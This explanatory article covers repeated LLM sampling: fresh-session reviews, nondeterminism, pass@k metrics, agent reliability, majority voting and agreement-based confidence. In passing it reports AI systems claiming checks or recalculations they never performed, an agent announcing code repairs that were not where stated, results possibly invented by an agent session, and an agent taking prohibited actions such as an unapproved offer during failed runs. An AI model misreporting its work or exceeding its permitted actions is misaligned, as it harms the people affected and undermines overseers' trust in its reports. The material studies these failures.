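- a second time in that session, with the first review in view;
- in a new session that contained the piece and the original request for it;
- in a new session that contained only the piece.

Running each condition three times produced 360 reviews. Song scored them with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that matched a planted error. A perfect review would score 100%.

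| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, piece only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded | 27.1% |
| New session, piece and request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

A second review in the same session scored 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a new session given only the piece, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). But much of the gap comes from the first run, and by the third the two were level. The new session's lead over a single review in the old session reversed in the second run, and the average difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed, based on run 1, that the new session clearly beat all three alternatives, and Song withdrew most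 of that claim in the second version.

The remaining advice is fairly narrow. Someone who wants a second review should open a new session for it. Even this result is less clear than it could be, because the old sessions reviewed in Korean and the new ones in English. The scoring program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors, so the mismatch could have helped either kind of session.

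By the program's count, reviews in a new session with only the piece found 27% of the planted errors. A clean report from a fresh session is thus poor evidence that a piece has no errors. Song ran into this when fresh sessions reviewed the paper itself. One found 15 errors, but it missed that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names, which a later session caught. (Models may also miss errors in text they take to be their own while correcting the same errors elsewhere, the "self-correction blind spot".)

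Results in programming are similar. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), a model made several quick attempts at each coding exercise, then retried the unsolved ones with reasoning switched on, either in the same conversation or in a fresh one. With four quick and four reasoning attempts, the model consistently solved more exercises in fresh conversations, but only a few more in each comparison. With two quick attempts, it did better in the same conversation in one comparison out of four. The paper concludes that the benefit of a fresh conversation is probably modest and that its size is still unknown.

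### Settings that allow a different answer

Two fresh sessions at temperature zero should in principle produce identical texts, so their agreement adds no evidence. In practice the texts can differ. In a 2025 experiment described in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and his colleagues sent a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs began with the same 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

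The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, for example, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. But if the two 4s are added first, the total is 1008, which rounds to 1010. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Other users' requests can therefore shift a token's probability very slightly, which matters only where two tokens are almost tied. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

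This accidental variation is no substitute for sampling. Suppose an answer depends on one token, and the model gives the two candidates probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. At temperature zero, nearly every run will pick the first, so the model will look certain. At a temperature of 1, almost half the runs will pick the second, and the user will see how close the choice was.

Stored responses can remove variation at any temperature. To save money, developers often have their programs store each response and return it when the same request comes in again. A hundred repeats then consist of one sample and 99 copies, with an agreement rate of 100%. Reusing the same random seed can have a similar effect. Prompt caching doesn't cause this problem, because it reuses only the processing of the input and the model still generates a new answer.

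Comparing the full text of two outputs usually reveals copying. Two separate samples can easily share a final answer of 75, but they rarely share every word of the working. If each token had a 95% chance of matching the token at the same position in the other sample, two 200-token solutions would be identical about once in 29,000 tries. Identical long answers at a moderate temperature are therefore a good reason to check for a cached response or a fixed seed.

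### Evidence that the repeat took place

A chatbot can report a check it never made, as ChatGPT did when it told Steven Schwartz it had double-checked a court case. In a more recent example from Huang and Zhang, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through 54 rounds of the counter program and reached the correct side. When the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, but it showed no recalculation and gave a new value that was wrong.

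The records of an experiment can raise the same doubt. Song ran the reviews through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and a separate session copied the findings into structured files without keeping the raw replies. Song later found that 92% of the finding descriptions from one run of single same-session reviews appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results. The session might have pasted real findings into the script, or it might have edited or invented them. Song could not tell which without the raw replies, and excluded the run.

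Excluding that run changed the paper's conclusions. It had scored only 19.4%, and including it would have given the fresh session a statistically significant lead over a single same-session review. Song also warns that the remaining runs have not been verified as clean.

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, audited announcements made by a coordinating agent on a platform where many AI agents cooperate. The agent regularly told the others that it had repaired a fault. Lei and Lei took the ten announcements that named a specific change to the code and searched for each change. They judged that four were not in the named file. They found two of those in a different file and one in a file of the same name in another directory. They could not reproduce their verdict on the fourth because they had not recorded the exact rule behind it.

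The audit therefore shows that the announcements were unreliable about where the repairs were, but not that any repair was missing. In three cases, the named file had not changed since the announcement. Lei and Lei count these as failures, even though an honest announcement would normally come after the change. Ten claims from one platform are too few to establish a general rate. If they were a random sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Lei and Lei also ran the announcing agent themselves and did not test whether the repaired code worked.

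Anyone running a repeat can avoid most of these disputes by saving the full text sent to the model and the raw reply, before a script or another model summarises them. The record should also include the time, the exact model version, the temperature, any seed, whether memory or a response store was on, the service's request identifier, and the rule for deciding whether two answers match. Lei and Lei kept timestamps and hashes (short codes that change if a file does) of the files they inspected, so that others can tell whether they are looking at the same version.

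## Running the same question many times and taking the most common answer

Repeated runs can show how reliably a system succeeds if someone can score each result. For example, if a program must pass a set of tests, a user can have the system write it twenty times and estimate the success rate from the share of attempts that pass, whether or not the attempts agree. A user who can't score the results can still take the most common answer by majority vote.

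### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k scored runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a system succeeds on each run independently with probability 0.9, its pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, and its pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

In practice the success rate is unknown, and researchers estimate both measures from n recorded runs, of which c succeeded. They count how many of the possible sets of k runs contain a success, and how many contain nothing else:

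pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are 15 ways to choose four runs from six. If five of the six runs succeed, all 15 choices include a success, so the estimated pass@4 is 100%. Five of the 15 leave out the failed run, so the estimated pass^4 is 33%.

Two systems with the same accuracy on single runs can differ in how consistently they solve each task. Suppose one system always solves 90% of its tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task 90% of the time. Both score 90% on single runs. Over four runs, the first system still scores 90% on both pass@4 (at least one run succeeds) and pass^4 (all four succeed), while the second scores 99.99% and 66%. Averaged over many questions, pass@k is the same as coverage, which helps only someone who can recognize a success. If nobody checks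 the result before it takes effect, pass^k is more relevant.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

If a system fails with probability f on each run, the probability that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on f is the value at which this probability equals 0.05. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such sets of n runs.

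| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For 30 runs or more, 3 ÷ n approximates the limit well. A single failure raises the limit noticeably, to nearly 8% for one failure in 60 runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that when every run succeeds, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which looks like certainty but does not establish that the true success rate is 100%.

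The limit from three hundred clean runs of one question applies only to that question, with that model version and those settings. A claim about a whole type of question requires testing many different questions of that type.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of steadiness on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts and ran 18 models six times on each prompt. The five best models were right on 96 to 98% of single runs. When a model had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four runs each, 16 runs in total, the average for the same five fell to 86%.

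Repeating an identical prompt accounts for little of this drop. When each prompt was run four times, the five models were right every time on an average of 95.5% of prompts, about 1.3 points below their single-try accuracy. Nearly all of the remaining drop came from requiring success on four different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of single tries, at least once in four on 97.9% of prompts, and all four times on 97.5%. Of the prompts it failed at least once, it failed most all four times, so repeating the identical prompt would seldom have led to a right answer.

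Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and half from prompts where the result varied. The scores shouldn't be taken as typical for easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in a panel of slightly older models had failed. Individual human volunteers answered 91% of the original prompts correctly.

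### Agents that succeed on some runs

Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a database, vary far more. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that operate a desktop computer. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 business tasks, each run 20 times, and *CoworkerBench* (2026) covers everyday office work among simulated colleagues.

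| Source | Agent or model | Runs per task | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 10 | about 78% | about 36% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 94% | 18% |
| *CoworkerBench* | Astra 6.2 max | 3 | 84% | 50% |

The rows can't be compared with each other, because more runs raise the first percentage and lower the second. Within one test, the two measures can also rank models differently. Among the models that attempted the 507 business tasks, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs (58%) but second on succeeding all 20 times (47%).

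A failed run by an agent can do harm that a later success doesn't undo. Astra 6.2 max solved 32 of the office tasks on some runs and failed them on others. In 16 of those tasks, the agent did something the task prohibited during a failed run, such as making an advertiser an unapproved offer. This also limits voting, because choosing the most common of three emails doesn't help if the agent has already sent all three.

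Some of the variation comes from the task description. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote instructions to state what would count as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. Removing randomness from the choice of words helped less reliably. With temperature set to zero and calculations that did not depend on batch size, two smaller models solved more tasks in all three attempts, but another solved fewer.

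Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose much more than reliability over 24 months of model releases, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper's consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 0.36 for four successes in five runs, and 1 for either five successes or five failures. A weak model can therefore get a high score by failing every time, which may partly explain why small models scored well.

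Choosing which old tests to rerun by their results can also mislead. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), reruns of recorded successes scored lower on average than the originals, and reruns of recorded failures scored higher. A recorded success is more likely than an average run to have been lucky. Across all tasks, the two changes nearly cancelled out, so a tester who reran only the successes would have wrongly concluded that the agent had become worse.

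### The self-consistency method

When there is no answer key, the repeats can still help to choose an answer. The self-consistency method of Wang and colleagues does this in four steps:

1. Ask the question in a way that makes the model write out its reasoning before the answer.
2. Draw a number of separate samples at a temperature above zero.
3. Extract the final answer from each sample and ignore the reasoning.
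4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

In one published example, a model is asked how far Henry travelled between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sample subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Both samples count as votes for 25, although their working differs.

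Early gains were large on the GSM8K word problems, where Google's PaLM-540B went from 56.5% to 74.4% when Wang and colleagues replaced one greedy answer with a vote among 40 samples. Gains were often smaller on questions that need less working. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the same model went from 79.0% to 80.7%. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, since voting can't select a right answer that the model seldom produces.

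This method counts every vote equally. Weighting the votes by each text's average probability per token barely changed accuracy on GSM8K (74.1%), while weighting them by the probability of the whole text lowered it to 59.9%. The second result is consistent with later work. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) found that the probability of the whole text is a poor guide to which of several answers to the same question is right.

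### Deciding which answers match

Counting votes requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Wang and colleagues prompted their models to end with "The answer is" and took the first number after those words, or the whole phrase for non-numerical questions. This works when the possible answers form a fixed set. They suggested the method could extend to open-ended text if there were a good test of whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

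Careless matching can change which answer is counted as the most common. If three of ten samples end with "£75", three with "75 pounds" and four with "£80", a program that compares the exact text returns £80 with four votes. A program that ignores the currency and compares only the numbers returns £75 with six. Rounding to the nearest hundred, however, would be too loose, because it would merge all ten answers and show perfect agreement. Whoever runs the check therefore needs to decide how to treat units, fractions, rounding and spelling, preferably before anyone sees the answers.

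For longer answers, a second model can judge whether two texts give the same answer, though it will make some mistakes. Kelly and colleagues used a model to compare each response with a reference answer, following written rules for numbers, units and choices. Another model audited the answers marked wrong and flagged 3% of them as possibly right. Matching two free-form samples with no reference answer is probably harder. When two long reports reach the same conclusion but disagree on half of their supporting facts, it is better to extract the individual claims and vote on each.

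Voting also needs a rule for samples with no answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, left out samples with no recognizable answer, which were at most 1.4% of samples for the two small models in the main experiment. The share can be much larger with reasoning models, because a model may reach its length limit before it answers. In a trial on eight questions, Qwen3.5-9B gave an answer in only 59% of samples, even with a limit of 8,192 tokens. If a program silently drops the rest, the vote covers only the attempts that finished within the limit, and their most common answer may differ from the one the unfinished attempts would have reached.

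### Two questions with the same accuracy

Suppose a single sample has a 40% chance of being right on each of two questions. On the scattered question, six wrong answers have a 10% chance each. On the concentrated question, one wrong answer has a 50% chance, and the remaining 10% consists of stray answers that never match one another.

With three samples of the scattered question, the right answer wins in these ways:

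- All three samples are right: 0.4³ = 0.064.
- Exactly two are right: 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288.
- One is right and the other two differ from each other, which makes a three-way tie. This has probability 3 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.36, and a random tie-break picks the right answer a third of the time, adding 0.12.

The total is 47.2%, compared with 40% for a single sample.

On the concentrated question, the first two lines are the same and add up to 0.352. Three-way ties are much rarer, because the two wrong samples usually match. The probability of one right answer, one common wrong answer and one stray is 0.12, and the probability of one right answer and two strays is 0.012. A third of their sum is 0.044, which brings the total to 39.6%.

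| Samples in the vote | Scattered question | Concentrated question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 40% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% |
| 40 | about 99% | about 25% |

As the number of samples grows further, the vote settles on each question's most common answer, which is wrong on the concentrated question. The decline is slow because 50% and 40% are close, so the less likely answer is often still ahead after 40 samples. A user who saw 20 votes against 16 would know that the samples disagreed, but couldn't tell from the count alone which answer was right.

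### A higher average with most questions worse off

Bahuguna measured how often real questions behave like the concentrated one. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond at least 64 times. For each question, Bahuguna compared the chance that a single answer was right with the chance that the most common of 64 answers was right.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
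|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote among 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the average, because the losses were mostly smaller than the gains. If a single sample is right 15% of the time, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 15 percentage points. If a single sample is right 60% of the time, voting can raise accuracy by up to 40 points. With four options, voting can raise accuracy from 30% by up to 70 points if the wrong votes split evenly among the other three.

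Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. In a hypothetical set of ten questions, a single sample is right 15% of the time on six of them, and a vote over many samples is almost never right. On three others, a single sample is right 60% of the time and the vote is almost always right. On the last question, both are always right. Average accuracy is 37% for single samples and about 40% for the vote.

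Voting slightly improved the average, which is what matters to someone who wants the most right answers over many questions. The number of questions it harmed matters more to someone who treats the winning answer to a single question as safer. On most of the harmed questions, the model's usual answer was wrong, and voting made the user more likely to receive it.

The evidence for a gain in the average is weaker than the evidence for harm. Bahuguna set aside 151 questions to test predictions made on the other 47. On the 151, voting left Qwen's average unchanged at 31.8%, so its whole gain came from the 47, which happened to be easier for it. The share of harmed questions among the 151 was still 60% for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Both models are weak on this benchmark, where guessing would score 25% and the wrong options were designed to look plausible.

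### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that average accuracy on a mixture of easy and hard questions can rise with the first few samples and then fall. They call a question easy if the most common answer among unlimited samples would be right, and hard if it would be wrong. They tested GPT-3.5 on AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims to check, with up to 1,000 samples per claim. On one easy claim, 67% of the samples gave the right verdict. On one hard claim, 34% gave the right verdict and 56% gave the same wrong one. More samples steadily raised accuracy on easy claims and lowered it on hard ones.

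An example with two answer options shows how this produces a peak. Suppose 60% of the questions are easy, and each sample gets them right 85% of the time. The rest are hard, and each sample gets them right 40% of the time.

| Samples in the vote | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
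| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% | 61% |

Voting quickly raises accuracy on the easy questions because the correct answer is much more common than the wrong one, and after five samples there is little left to gain. On the hard questions, the wrong answer leads by a smaller margin, so accuracy falls slowly and keeps falling long after it has stopped rising on the easy ones. With 101 samples, the vote is less accurate overall than a single sample.

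For mixtures like this, Chen and colleagues derive the best number of samples. If a share α of the questions is easy, and single samples are right with probability p on easy questions and q on hard ones, it is roughly

2 × log[α(2p − 1) ÷ ((1 − α)(1 − 2q))] ÷ log[q(1 − q) ÷ (p(1 − p))]

The example gives 5.2, which matches the peak at five. The paper's more general method fits a curve to a few samples per question, but it needs the right answers to those questions to tell the easy ones from the hard ones. It can therefore be used to tune a system on a test set with known answers before the system is used on similar questions, but a user can't use it to decide when to stop sampling on a single question whose answer is unknown.

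### When to stop sampling

Wang and colleagues recommended starting with 5 or 10 samples, which gave most of the gain in their experiments. A user who has planned a larger vote can often stop early without changing the result, because the remaining samples may be too few for another answer to catch up. Suppose that after seven of ten planned samples, one answer has five votes and the next has one. The lead is four and only three samples remain, so the outcome can't change.

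Looser stopping rules save more computing but can change the result. Bahuguna tested one that drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise continued to 64. It used about 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama, saving about a third of the computing, and its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the full 64-sample vote. None of the 22 variations tested on each model, which used different thresholds and either four or eight initial samples, beat the full vote by a meaningful margin.

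The voting rule, including the number of samples, has to be set before sampling starts. Someone who stops when the expected answer takes the lead will confirm that answer far too often. If a model gives each of two answers half of the time, the expected answer wins a vote among exactly nine samples 50% of the time. If the user instead stops as soon as the expected answer leads, with a limit of nine samples, it wins 75% of the time. People do something similar without noticing when they accept the first answer if it looks right and regenerate it if it doesn't.

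### What voting can add on current models

Most of the evidence for voting comes from models that did little reasoning before they answered. Bahuguna tried and failed to repeat the experiment with three reasoning models. The hosting service did not offer one of them, and the other two produced so much reasoning that they often reached the length limit, which was set to keep costs affordable, without answering.

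Kelly and colleagues did not test voting on newer models, but their results give an upper limit on how much it could have improved accuracy. A vote among four samples can be right only if at least one sample is right. The share of questions where this happens is called pass@4, so the gain from voting cannot exceed pass@4 minus single-try accuracy.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Most that a four-sample vote could add |
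|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 0.1 points |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 1.1 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 1.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 3.0 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 10.6 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 14.9 points |

High scores leave little room for any method to improve results, but that is only part of the explanation. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was wrong on 31% of single tries, and picking the right answer whenever it appeared among four samples would have corrected nearly half of those errors. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it would have corrected about one in twenty errors. A real vote would gain less, because the right answer would also have to be the most common. So on short, simple questions, voting may still be worthwhile with a small, cheap model but is close to useless with the best one. Voting could help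 the best models more on harder problems, where their answers may vary more, but these figures do not measure that.

On text problems, extra computing can also be used for longer reasoning within each attempt. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of mathematical and rule-following problem families it got right all 16 times rose from 55% to 97.5%. On vision tasks, that share rose only from 67% to 70%.

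## Reading the agreement rate as a confidence score

A majority vote returns an answer whether ten samples split 10–0 or 4–3–3, but the split may also show how far to trust that answer. Developers often build automated systems that accept an answer if enough samples agree and otherwise pass the question to a person or a larger model. This works only if answers with higher agreement are more likely to be correct, and the strength of that relationship varies a great deal between models and kinds of question.

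### Turning agreement into a number

For short answers, the simplest score is the agreement rate, the share of samples that give the most common answer. It ignores how the other samples split. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2024) compares it with two scores that take this split into account. One is the gap between the shares of the two most common answers, and the other uses entropy, which measures how widely the samples are spread over different answers.

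Long answers rarely match in full, so *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares them sentence by sentence. The model generates a main answer at temperature 0 and 20 more samples at temperature 1. A second model checks each sentence of the main answer against each sample and outputs yes if the sample supports it or no if it doesn't. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and any other output as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average across the samples. If a claimed birthplace gets 15 no's and 5 yes's, that sentence scores 0.75 and the birthplace is probably made up. Checking an eight-sentence answer takes 160 comparisons.

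Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. When the method ranked sentences from most to least suspicious, its average precision (the share of flagged sentences that contained an error, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs) was 93%, compared with 73% for a random ranking. Its average precision for finding accurate sentences was 67%, compared with 27% at random. Scores for whole passages correlated with the human ratings at 0.78. Replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised this correlation to 0.86.

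Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before it measures their spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten samples per question at temperature 1 and had a language model judge whether pairs of answers entailed each other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group because, as answers to the same question, each implies the other. If p is the share of samples in a group, then

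semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all the groups. (This is the version for users who can't see the model's token probabilities.)

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia. It answers Canberra six times, in various wordings, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. These shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the semantic entropy, which totals 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. A program that compared exact texts would also get 2.30 for ten different wordings of "Canberra".

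| How ten samples split | Agreement rate | Semantic entropy | Gap between top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 100 points |
| 6, 4 | 60% | 0.67 | 20 points |
| 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 0.90 | 30 points |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.23 | 50 points |

The last three rows have the same agreement rate, but the other two scores rank them in opposite orders. The 6–4 split looks the most certain of the three by entropy, because it has only two answers, and the least certain by the gap, because its second answer appears four times. Lyu and colleagues found no score that was best for every model and dataset.

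Grouping answers by meaning also requires deciding how much detail matters. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

### Calibration and ranking

One way a confidence score can be good is to be calibrated, which means that answers with a score of 70%, for example, are right 70% of the time. Researchers measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by score, take the absolute difference between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighted by the number of answers. Suppose one bin has 60 answers that average 95% agreement and are right 75% of the time, and another has 40 that average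 55% and are right half of the time. The expected calibration error is then 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 percentage points, or 0.14.

AUROC measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If three right answers have agreement rates of 100%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 80% and 40%, there are six pairs to compare. The right answer has the higher rate in four pairs, the same rate in one and the lower rate in one, so the AUROC is 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75. Scores assigned at random give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

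Someone who gives every answer a score of 70%, on a test where 70% are right, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but can make the calibration better or worse. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a constant score of 50% gets 0.25.

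### The case for using agreement

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and datasets, covering trivia, biology and simple arithmetic. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping by meaning and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true. Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed. They state that it does not help with errors a model makes consistently, for example because it learned a common misconception.

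Lyu and colleagues drew 40 samples per question on nine reasoning datasets. For GPT-4, the agreement rate had a Brier score of 0.119 (lower is better), compared with 0.154 for the better of two ways of asking the model to state its confidence. For GPT-3.5, the scores were 0.221 and 0.271, so its stated confidence was worse than assigning 50% confidence to every answer. Three to five samples were enough for a noticeable improvement, and the gains levelled off at 15 to 20.

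These models lacked the long reasoning phase of newer ones. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine small reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions. They compared each answer with 100 further samples and scored it by the share that matched. The AUROC averaged 0.836, against 0.635 for stated confidence. Calibration was much better in mathematics (expected calibration error 0.037) than on factual questions (0.144). This may be because slips in a calculation vary more between samples than misremembered facts do, but Zollo and colleagues did not test that explanation.

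The most striking figure in favour of agreement is an R² of 0.995 between accuracy and the stability of repeated answers, reported in a 2026 forum post by an engineer, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*. An R² of 1 would mean that every point lay exactly on a straight line. The engineer asked four models for the total playing time, in hours, of a season in each of eight sports leagues. Each question was asked in five new sessions with web search on and memory off, because memory had made the answers artificially consistent. The engineer then repeated the whole procedure once.

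This produced 320 answers. The other 320 of the study's 640 questions were simpler ones about final scores that tested whether a model knew anything about a league without searching. Each point in the analysis is an average of five answers, which gives 64 points, with an R² of 0.94. The figure of 0.995 applies to the 52 points left after the engineer dropped points where the model had declined a simpler question. That figure describes how a model does on a topic over five attempts, not whether a particular answer is right.

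Part of the fit also follows from how the measures are defined, because one wrong answer among mostly right ones always lowers both. The post defines accuracy as closeness to the true number, and stability as one minus the standard deviation divided by the mean. Suppose four of five answers are exactly right and the fifth is 15% too low. Average accuracy is then 97% and stability is about 94%. If the fifth answer is 30% too low, accuracy falls to 94% and stability to about 87%.

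The exceptions are therefore more informative than the trend. Of the five points furthest from the line in the full data, four were more stable than accurate, and for some of these the model had repeatedly guessed too high a number of games. Dropping the topics on which models declined to answer a simpler question removed such cases from this dataset, but eight sports leagues are too few to show that it would work elsewhere. The post describes the work as exploratory. Its evidence against relying on stated confidence is clearer, because stated confidence had an R² of 0.02 with accuracy across all 64 points.

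### Ding's audit

A much larger test gives a less favourable result. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports on 53 participants in a graduate computer science course who ran three GPT-4.1 models on GPQA-Diamond and AIME. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, 265,000 in total. Each participant made one comparison on a shared set of questions: the smallest model (nano) against the middle one (mini), mini with and without a chain of thought, or mini against the full GPT-4.1.

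Ding measured the rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the most common answer was right. It was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA-Diamond (0.20 to 0.38), as expected given AIME's much larger range of possible answers. Converted to AUROC using the share of right answers, GPT-4.1's correlation of 0.20 on GPQA-Diamond becomes at most about 0.62, and the highest correlation, 0.59, becomes at most about 0.87.

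The next table shows how this affects a rule that accepts GPQA-Diamond answers with at least 80% agreement. The last column is calculated from the others. Mini appears twice without a chain of thought because different participants ran it for different comparisons.

| Model | Wrong overall | Answers with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
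| GPT-4.1 mini (compared with chain of thought) | 48% | 59% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 42% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (compared with GPT-4.1) | 48% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

On questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, it was wrong 48% of the time, hardly better than its overall 52%. Its answers agreed more than mini's but were no more accurate. On 28% of the questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got a wrong majority answer with high agreement, so many of these errors did not depend on one person's prompt. Mini with a chain of thought gave the most useful scores, although Ding found that the chain of thought improved accuracy more clearly than it improved the correlation.

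Some of the agreement reflected an option's position rather than its content. In a control experiment on 48 questions, Ding put the four options in two new random orders and drew 50 samples for each. Mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, although D would be correct 25% of the time in a balanced set. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, but these drops are uncertain with so few questions. A model that picks "C" in 48 of 50 samples may therefore be biased toward C, whatever it contains. A user can check for this by shuffling the options and counting how often each option's content is chosen, rather than each letter.

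Ding also compared agreement with two other scores on 50 GPQA-Diamond questions, using mini. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for the model's stated confidence, and 0.19 for the probability it gave to "True" when asked about its own answer. The margins of error were too wide to rank them. Stated confidence did better when Ding used it to decide which answers to withhold, but 11 of the 50 questions had no readable confidence figure, and the other 39 may have been easier.

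A smaller check sampled three Claude models ten times on each of 48 GPQA-Diamond questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall (63% against 58%), and only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. As with GPT-4.1, the model that agreed with itself most was not the one whose agreement best indicated a correct answer. Ding could not control the temperature in this check.

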